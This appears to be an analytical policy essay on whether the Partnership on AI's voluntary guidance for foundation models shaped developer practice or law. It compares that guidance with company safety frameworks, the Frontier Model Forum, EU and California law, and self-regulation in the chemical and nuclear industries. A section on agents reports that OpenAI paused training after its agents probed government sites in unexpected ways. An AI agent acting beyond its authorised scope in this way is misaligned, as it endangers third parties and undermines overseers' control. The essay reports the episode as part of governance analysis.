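Most of the evidence that developers took up the guidance consists of endorsements, which are the weakest kind of evidence. Joelle Pineau of Meta called it one of the most comprehensive and nuanced frameworks for building models openly, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called it "unique in its depth and scope". Both had helped lead the Partnership's board, and neither promised that their company would follow the guidance.

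GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers share code, co-hosted a 2024 workshop on open models that led to a report by the Partnership. In *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), GitHub called the report an important step forward for responsible practices. This too is an endorsement, and GitHub was partly endorsing its own work.

*Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a Stanford University policy brief, cited the guidance alongside new government measures and described it as recommending against open release of the most capable models. The text on the Partnership's website is a little milder, since it keeps open release as a possibility for later.

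The Partnership also took the guidance to governments itself. It used the guidance in its *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), a submission to an American agency studying open models, and later offered the guidance to European officials as a model for their own work. These submissions show that the Partnership wanted governments to use the guidance, but not that any government did.

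There is very little evidence that developers have reported using the guidance. The Partnership planned yearly case examples or analysis from a group that would apply it. In August 2026, the Partnership's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* listed six publications, the latest from November 2024. None of their titles suggests a developer's account of applying the guidance.

The OECD's entry for the guidance in its catalogue of AI tools, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, records no use cases either. This is weak evidence, because the catalogue relies on users to submit them. But DeepMind used the same catalogue to publicise its rules on data workers, so at least one developer knew how to use it.

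The Partnership's page for the guidance lists contributors and supporters but no company that has adopted it. By contrast, organisations signed up to the synthetic media framework by name and had to report. The Partnership asked for less on frontier models, where its members had far more at stake.

Some of the recommended practices are now common among leading developers, but that alone doesn't show that the guidance influenced them. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts red-team GPT-4 and published an account of the risks they found in March 2023, seven months before the guidance appeared. Employees of the same companies were in the working group, so the Partnership was probably writing down practices that some of the companies already had.

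### Where developers made their decisions

By the time the guidance came out, developers had begun to write their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The frameworks differ in detail, but in each the company describes a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards before going further.

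The Partnership's checklist has no threshold. A threshold gives people inside and outside a company something to point to when they think a model has become too dangerous. But the company chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and can rewrite the framework later.

Law has since become a second influence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models covered by the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework to set out its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires, and says the two documents together describe its practices.

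Governments also got developers to make a shared promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below that point, they would not develop or deploy it. The commitments were voluntary and each company could set its own limits, but they contained a clear rule about when to stop.

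| | Who set the terms | Is there a danger threshold? | What should happen if the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Partnership's guidance | The Partnership, with companies, researchers and civil society | No | Address the risk and adjust deployment plans |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Each company | Yes, chosen by the company | Stronger safeguards before going further |
| Seoul commitments | Governments and companies | Yes, but each company defines its own | No development or deployment |

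The Partnership involved a wider range of people in writing its guidance than any single company did in writing its own framework, which may have made thresholds harder to agree on. It could still have recommended that each developer choose and publish its own thresholds. The guidance does recommend this for severe risks to the labour market, but not for weapons or cyberattacks.

### Why the developers built a narrower body

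On 26 July 2023, while the Partnership's working group was still drafting, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models. Google and Microsoft had founded the Partnership, OpenAI had belonged to it for years, and all four companies had people in the working group. This raises the question of why they created a new body when they could have expanded the Partnership's safety programme.

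The companies never explained this directly. In their joint statement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), they praised the Partnership's "important contributions" and promised to look for ways to collaborate with it. They said they were creating the Forum because frontier models needed better safety standards and tests, which its members had the technical expertise to develop, and because companies and governments needed secure ways to share information. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, added that the Forum was "well-positioned to act quickly".

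The need for secrecy is the most convincing of these reasons. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, they had since exchanged jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The Forum also provided legal protection for intellectual property and made sure the exchanges complied with competition law. No company would want to show a list of working attacks to more than 100 organisations, some of them news outlets, and publishing the list would help attackers.

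The same channel can serve commercial interests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that extract results from American models to improve their own. Copying may well be a security problem, because the copy could lack the original's safeguards. It also threatens sales, and the Forum has no directors from outside the industry who might object to treating the security and commercial concerns as the same.

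The Frontier Model Forum's six directors come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), while about half the Partnership's directors come from non-profits. The Forum's founders had promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds, but the report doesn't mention one. A company that wanted quick agreement on technical matters, without first debating facial recognition or wages with its critics, would probably find the Forum more comfortable, though none of the founders gave this as a reason for creating it.

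Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the new Frontier Model Forum as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum states in *Our mission* that it does not lobby and that its member companies' fees pay for its work.

The Frontier Model Forum's membership conditions are stricter than the Partnership's in one important respect. The 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page required a company to provide evidence of safety reviews that could delay or suspend a model's deployment. Partners need only believe in the Partnership's tenets and try to uphold them. However, the Forum's members decide for themselves whether a company has met the standard, and they all have an interest in not setting it too high.

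The Forum also tends to claim too much credit. In its annual report, it says it played a "key role in pioneering" companies' safety frameworks. But Anthropic published the first of them when the Forum was less than two months old and had not yet announced an executive director. The Forum has a better claim to have helped with what followed, through detailed reports on how to set thresholds, test for dangerous abilities and use outside assessors.

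It did this on much less money than the Partnership had. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, while the Partnership took in $9.0 million in 2024. A separate $12 million fund, paid for by the founding companies and several philanthropic donors, supports outside research. One of the fund's grants helped pay for a 322-question test on practical problems in virology, which shows whether a model could help someone with dangerous laboratory work.

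The Partnership seems to have accepted this division of labour. Its guidance directs frontier developers to the Forum for help with assessing new risks and evaluating their models. That was sensible, since the Forum's members had the models and the people who knew how to test them. But it meant that the Partnership recommended evaluations only in general terms, while another organisation worked out what a dangerous result would look like.

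### The developers outside the Forum

A defender of the Partnership could reply that it was never meant to serve only the largest laboratories. The Forum's members must have the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and it defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Very few organisations can build one. GitHub alone hosts about 1.6 million AI-related projects, and most of the people behind them presumably have no safety team or framework of their own.

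The Partnership aimed its later work more at such people. Commenters on the 2023 draft had stressed that responsibility extends beyond the original provider, especially when a model is open. The Partnership's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, published in July 2024, therefore divided the work of reducing risk among several groups, including the provider and those who adapt a model, host it for others or build applications with it.

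Suppose a start-up takes an open model, retrains it on medical notes and sells it to clinics through a hosting service. The original provider can document the model's limits, but it may not know the start-up exists, and it can't withdraw weights that others have already downloaded. Someone closer to the patients has to check the product, and a framework written only for frontier laboratories would give that person very little guidance.

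The Forum focuses on severe threats to public safety, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Partnership's guidance also covers harms outside that field. Seven of its 22 guidelines concern effects on society, including workers' pay, human rights and job losses. The guidance includes a rule relevant to underpaid data workers, for example, which the Forum's reports probably lack.

This is a good argument for broad guidance, but it would be stronger with evidence that small developers use it. Even the maker of a specialised open model has 10 guidelines to work through, including regular red-teaming and a formal system for managing risk. A company with four employees may not manage all of that. The argument also does not satisfy those who had hoped the Partnership would restrain the few companies building the most dangerous systems.

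### Agents and the halt of 2026

In November 2024 the Partnership named AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf with some independence, as its next focus. In September 2025 it published a report on detecting agents' failures while they are still acting. The report recommended closer monitoring when the stakes are higher, when an action is harder to undo, and when the agent has access to more tools. For example, an agent that drafts emails needs less monitoring than one that sends payments.

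The older guidance is outdated on this subject. It lists as a possible sign of a frontier model that people can use the model to take actions directly in the real world. This made some sense in 2023, when most models only produced text or images. By 2026, ordinary assistants could book travel and edit files, so a provider that applied the test literally would have to treat many of them as frontier models.

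OpenAI had a much more serious problem with agents. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company paused after its agents probed government sites in unexpected ways, and that this was its second pause in three months.

OpenAI made the decision itself, and the Partnership is not known to have taken part. The leading developers also did not follow a common rule that year about when to slow down. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic had argued, days before OpenAI announced new safety measures, that its safeguards were solid enough for it to continue. Anthropic supported this with a 186-page risk report. Each company was judging its own models, though both may have been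 right.

OpenAI has since said it will develop voluntary standards with other frontier laboratories, "with or without government support". It also wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The Partnership's guidance offers little help with that decision. The September halt concerned models that OpenAI was still training, and the checklist for models kept inside a company has no guideline on monitoring a model in use, reporting an incident or suspending a training run.

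## Whether a voluntary body can stand in for a state

A state with suitable laws could have ordered OpenAI's pause in September 2026 and examined the models before allowing training to resume. The Partnership can't do either, so its effect on the most serious risks depends largely on how it affects lawmaking.

Rebecca Finlay and other defenders think voluntary guidance prepares the way for law, while critics such as Ochigame and Thomas Metzinger think it delays law. It may do neither, if governments act for their own reasons and would have passed much the same laws without the Partnership.

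If guidance prepares the way for law, its wording or practices should appear in official texts, preferably with credit. If it delays law, legislators or lobbyists should be pointing to it as a reason to wait. If it does neither, governments should be taking their ideas and timing from elsewhere. A citation is fairly weak evidence for any of these, since officials often look for supporting references after they have decided.

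### The Partnership as an adviser to governments

The Partnership said in 2016 that it did not intend to lobby. In its chronology, it dates its entry into "the policy sphere" to 2023, when partners met in New York for its first Policy Forum. The meeting led to a Policy Steering Committee, and the Partnership then continued the discussion at the British summit at Bletchley Park. A European Steering Committee followed in 2025.

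The Partnership had been advising officials for years before it made this work a regular programme in 2023. It drafted a statement on risk scores for California's Judicial Council in 2018. *Panel members suggested references*, a document from the American standards agency NIST, lists one of the Partnership's staff, Christine Custis, as a speaker on the agency's framework for managing AI risk. The Partnership still told NIST that it was neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation, though it aimed to "inform policy" (Partnership on AI, 2024).

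The chronology lists several official citations as signs of influence, but one is partly wrong. The Partnership says that "the National Security Council" cited ABOUT ML, the Partnership's project on documenting AI systems, in recommendations to Congress in 2020 and highlighted it as a model. The citation actually comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress set up in 2018, and not from the National Security Council, which advises the president. The slip is easy to understand, because the opening note to NSCAI's own *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the commission a "Council".

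The claim about a model is harder to excuse. The commission recommended that security agencies document the data behind their AI systems and where it came from. In a footnote, it gave datasheets for datasets as an industry example and suggested ABOUT ML, which it called "an evolving body of work", as further reading. It also cited the Partnership's report on jail risk scores as one of several sources on problems with fairness. The 2021 version, NSCAI's *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the reference to ABOUT ML.

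The commission also had ties to the Partnership. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* listed Eric Horvitz of Microsoft (then chair of the Partnership's board), Andrew Moore of Google and Andy Jassy of Amazon among the commission's members. This was not improper, but because the Partnership's chair sat on the commission, its footnote is weak evidence of the Partnership's reach.

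### One passage that may come from the Partnership

A better candidate is NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of technical ways to show where images, sound, video and text come from. In the draft published in April 2024, the section on current approaches opened by distinguishing methods that "directly disclose" the use of AI to an audience, such as labels and visible watermarks, from "indirect disclosure techniques", such as hidden watermarks and embedded metadata.

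The Partnership had built its 2023 framework on synthetic media around the same pair of terms. It had answered NIST's request for information in February 2024 and held a listening session to inform the work. NIST wrote that the draft reflected what respondents had told it. In its comments on the draft, the Partnership noted that the terminology "mirrors the language PAI has used" and asked NIST to use the terms throughout.

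The Partnership probably influenced the passage. It had coined or at least promoted the terms and had a way to reach the drafters, and the terms appeared two months later. But NIST didn't credit the Partnership in the passage or the acknowledgements, and other respondents may have used the same language.

In the final version of November 2024, NIST dropped the passage from the opening of the section and divided the methods into tracking a file's origins and detecting synthetic content. But it added a section on how people perceive and use such information. The Partnership had asked for more attention to audiences, but other commenters may have wanted that too.

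Even if the Partnership deserves full credit for the passage, the passage required nobody to label anything. NIST wrote the report under an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. No binding law is known to contain wording that can be traced to the Partnership.

The chronology also lists citations in 2024 by four other American bodies, including the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The Partnership had responded to NTIA's consultation on AI accountability in June 2023. The following March, NTIA (2024) called for independent audits of high-risk AI systems. Hogan Lovells' *NTIA issues report on recommended federal government actions to promote accountable AI* reports that the agency also said such audits are no substitute for inspection and oversight by regulators. NTIA therefore wanted considerably more than voluntary guidance even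 after hearing from the Partnership, which is weak evidence against the idea that such guidance makes officials complacent.

### The European code of practice

The Partnership came closest to binding law in Europe. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the code of practice explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explained, companies that decline are still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that they comply.

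Drafting of the code of practice for the EU AI Act began in September 2024 and involved nearly 1,000 stakeholders in four working groups. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, the Partnership's account of the process, says that the Partnership contributed to all four groups and sent written comments on several drafts. It also says that the final code reflects most of the Partnership's recommendations.

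That may be true, but the Partnership didn't list the recommendations or show which clauses changed because of them. Hundreds of other participants also commented on the same drafts. The Partnership was more specific about what was still missing: guidance on which information companies should make public, more detail on outside evaluations, and legal protection for the evaluators.

Some of the Partnership on AI's earlier advice suited the code poorly. In November 2024 it suggested that European officials revise their guidance regularly, tailor it to the type of model and release, and extend it beyond model providers to those who adapt or host models. The Act already separated general-purpose models with "systemic risk" from the rest, so officials did not need advice to treat models differently. They also could not easily extend the code to adapters and hosts in general, because it explains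 duties that the Act places on model providers.

Participation was also less equal than the number of stakeholders suggests. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the European Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. A month later, the Partnership praised the process as a valuable precedent and didn't mention this complaint, though it might have been expected to, since it exists to give civil society a hearing beside companies.

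The history of these laws is the best test of the three claims. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the Partnership published its guidance on foundation models. The Partnership then helped with a code that the Act had called for. It may have improved the details, but there is no sign that it sped up or delayed the law.

The defenders are right that some of the new rules grew out of voluntary practice. The European code and California's law on frontier AI both require the largest developers to have a written safety framework, which several had already adopted by choice. But legislators took this requirement from the companies' own frameworks and the promises made at the Seoul summit. The Partnership's guidance, which lacked danger thresholds, was at most a minor source.

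### What a law adds

A state can compel disclosure, inspect companies, punish them, and bind those that would prefer to stay out. Until recently, no state used these powers specifically on frontier models. The table shows the status of these powers in early December 2026.

| Power | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compel disclosure | California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
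| Inspect | Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model and access to it | Powers began on 2 August 2026 |
| Punish | The Commission can fine a provider of such a model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers began on 2 August 2026 |
| Punish | New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
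| Bind companies that do not join | The EU AI Act covers any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market | Duties began on 2 August 2025 |

California's law shows how compulsory disclosure differs from a request for case studies. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that has trained a frontier model must publish its framework and follow it. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also send that office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

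A million dollars is a small sum to such a company, but European fines could be much larger. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a penalty of €600 million, roughly ten times what the Partnership took in during its first eight years of accounts. The Commission can also restrict a model or order a recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. It has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how firmly it will use them.

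Law can also settle a question that voluntary guidance leaves to the company. Under the Partnership's loose definition, Meta could decide for itself whether Llama 3.1 405B was a frontier model. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> for that model. The Act gives providers of older models until August 2027 to comply. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it can't choose a less strict category for itself.

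The Partnership called the threshold an imprecise proxy for risk, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) pointed out that it ignores the computing power a model uses after training, which can add a great deal of capability. A flexible definition may track danger better if it is applied honestly, but a number is much easier to enforce.

The Act binds companies that decline to cooperate, whereas a company can avoid the Partnership's guidance by ignoring it. Meta, although a partner, said in July 2025 that it would not sign the European code, and xAI, which is not on the Partnership's list of partners for 2025, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applied to both companies, and European Commission (2025) said that xAI would have to show by other means that it met the duties on transparency and copyright.

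Signing the code is voluntary, but once a company signs, the European Commission, as regulator, focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows the code, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission also meets signatories regularly. On 17 July 2026, its AI Office discussed with them how information about the real-world use of models could help assess risks after release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

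States can be slow to regulate and can change their plans. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and its duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The duties were delayed because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In the meantime, companies that want to behave well still need advice, which the Partnership can give. That advice does much less for a job applicant whom a careless company's software treats unfairly.

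### Responsible Care

Other industries have tried self-regulation for long enough that researchers could measure the results. The chemical industry's main programme is Responsible Care, which the American trade association adopted in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association required its members to commit to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and avoiding accidents. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members that broke the codes.

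King and Lenox studied Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register in which plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry. A plant that released more than expected counted as dirty, even if it was small. This let them test whether Responsible Care members improved faster than other companies.

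King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

Members might have differed from non-members in ways the comparison missed, but a later study with a different method found something similar. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members.

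The same two economists found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013). They estimated that taking part reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion is expensive for the plant's owner and embarrassing for the whole industry, while a steady release of chemicals mainly harms the neighbours. If so, voluntary programmes work best where companies already have strong reasons of their own to improve.

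Anyone relying on the Partnership to protect outsiders from harm has reason to worry. A developer loses customers if its model often fails, so it may welcome advice on testing, but it loses much less if the people who label its data earn too little or if someone uses its image generator to humiliate a stranger.

All these findings depended on facts that a government had forced companies to disclose. Without the federal register, researchers would have had to rely on the members' own accounts of their progress, which is roughly what the Partnership's case studies provide. California's incident reports could eventually give AI researchers something better if the state publishes enough detail.

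### The nuclear operators

American nuclear companies founded a much stronger body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visits each plant, watches the operators at work and compares what they do with detailed standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, so a poor performer is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

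Plants became far more reliable. INPO's president, James Ellis, told a federal commission in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to almost none. But INPO wasn't the only reason. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, tightened its rules after the accident, and owners had a strong commercial reason to keep their reactors running.

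The sociologist Joseph Rees showed in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how much INPO's peer pressure relied on the regulator. INPO had warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe criticism of its managers, and the top two executives soon left.

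Nuclear operators were candid with their peers even though a powerful regulator backed INPO, because INPO kept its grades from the public. This bears on a common argument for the Partnership, that companies speak more freely when no regulator is present. Companies can be candid under a regulator, but they may need some secrecy to do so, and the public then has to trust that the regulator is paying attention.

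Nuclear power was unusually well suited to voluntary governance. The companies were few and mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by sharing good methods. They also knew that another serious accident anywhere could close everyone's plants. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers, and a scandal at one company might send business to its rivals.

### The White House pledges

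In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. These were promises to a government, so they carried more political weight than the Partnership's tenets, but no agency could enforce them as a set.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned each commitment into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they had met those criteria. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

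A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, since the scores measured disclosure and a company may have good reasons to keep security measures quiet. But a promise that outsiders can't check gives them little protection, and the companies had known for up to two years that people would be looking. Eight of the 16 companies are on the Partnership's partner list for 2025. Whatever those eight learned there about openness, disclosure under the promise to the White House was still very uneven across the industry.

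### Conditions for success

These cases suggest six conditions that help a voluntary body change what companies do. The list is based on only a handful of cases, and INPO met all six conditions, so it is hard to know which mattered most.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards specific enough to break | Partly | Yes | Partly: a living wage for data workers, but "best efforts" on much else |
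| Inspection by someone other than the company | No | Yes | No |
| A cost for falling short | No | Yes, through peers and insurance | No |
| Membership of nearly all the companies that matter | Partly | Yes | Partly: no Anthropic or xAI |
| A strong shared interest in one another's conduct | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| A regulator ready to step in | Partly, for some kinds of pollution | Yes | No regulator enforces its guidance |

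The Partnership meets none of these conditions in full, but it could do better on some without new law. It could write more rules as definite as those DeepMind adopted on pay, and make outside checks a condition of being named as a supporter.

Inspections and penalties would probably drive the Partnership's members away, since they would lose so little by leaving. The Frontier Model Forum includes more of the leading developers, but it has no independent inspectors either. INPO could be strict with its members largely because leaving would have caused them trouble with insurers and the NRC.

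A government could create similar pressure in AI by giving legal weight to an outside body's inspections, or by applying closer scrutiny to companies that refuse them. The European code is a modest step in that direction. It gives signatories a simpler way to show that they comply, while the Commission keeps the power to investigate and fine them.

### Whether anyone asked it to replace the state

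The Partnership can fairly reply that it never claimed to do a state's work. Finlay has repeatedly said that governments should regulate. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, the Partnership's comparison of policy frameworks, classes its own guidance as "Voluntary", with no institution to oversee it, and the EU AI Act as "Binding". In its study of how companies document the effects of their models, the Partnership listed misaligned incentives among the obstacles and told policymakers to explore where rules were needed. It also asked them to plan national systems for monitoring models after release.

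By that standard, calling the Partnership a failure because it can't fine anyone would be unfair. But some people did use voluntary bodies as a reason to do without law. When NTIA called for audits in 2024, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation said that policymakers "should instead rely on voluntary frameworks", which she thought were more adaptable and effective (ITIF, *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report*, 2024). The Partnership listed the center among its partners for 2025.

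Omaar was talking about voluntary frameworks in general and didn't mention the Partnership. No legislature is known to have dropped or weakened a bill because the Partnership existed. The claim that it delayed legislation is therefore unproven, although a politician could have decided to wait because of it without saying so.

The Partnership could make its work harder to misuse in this way. Each time it publishes guidance, it could identify the recommendations that companies are unlikely to follow unless the law requires it, and say that governments should make them mandatory. It has the evidence to do this for data workers' pay and incident reporting. Some corporate members would object, and legislators would then know which rules the industry was unwilling to adopt voluntarily.
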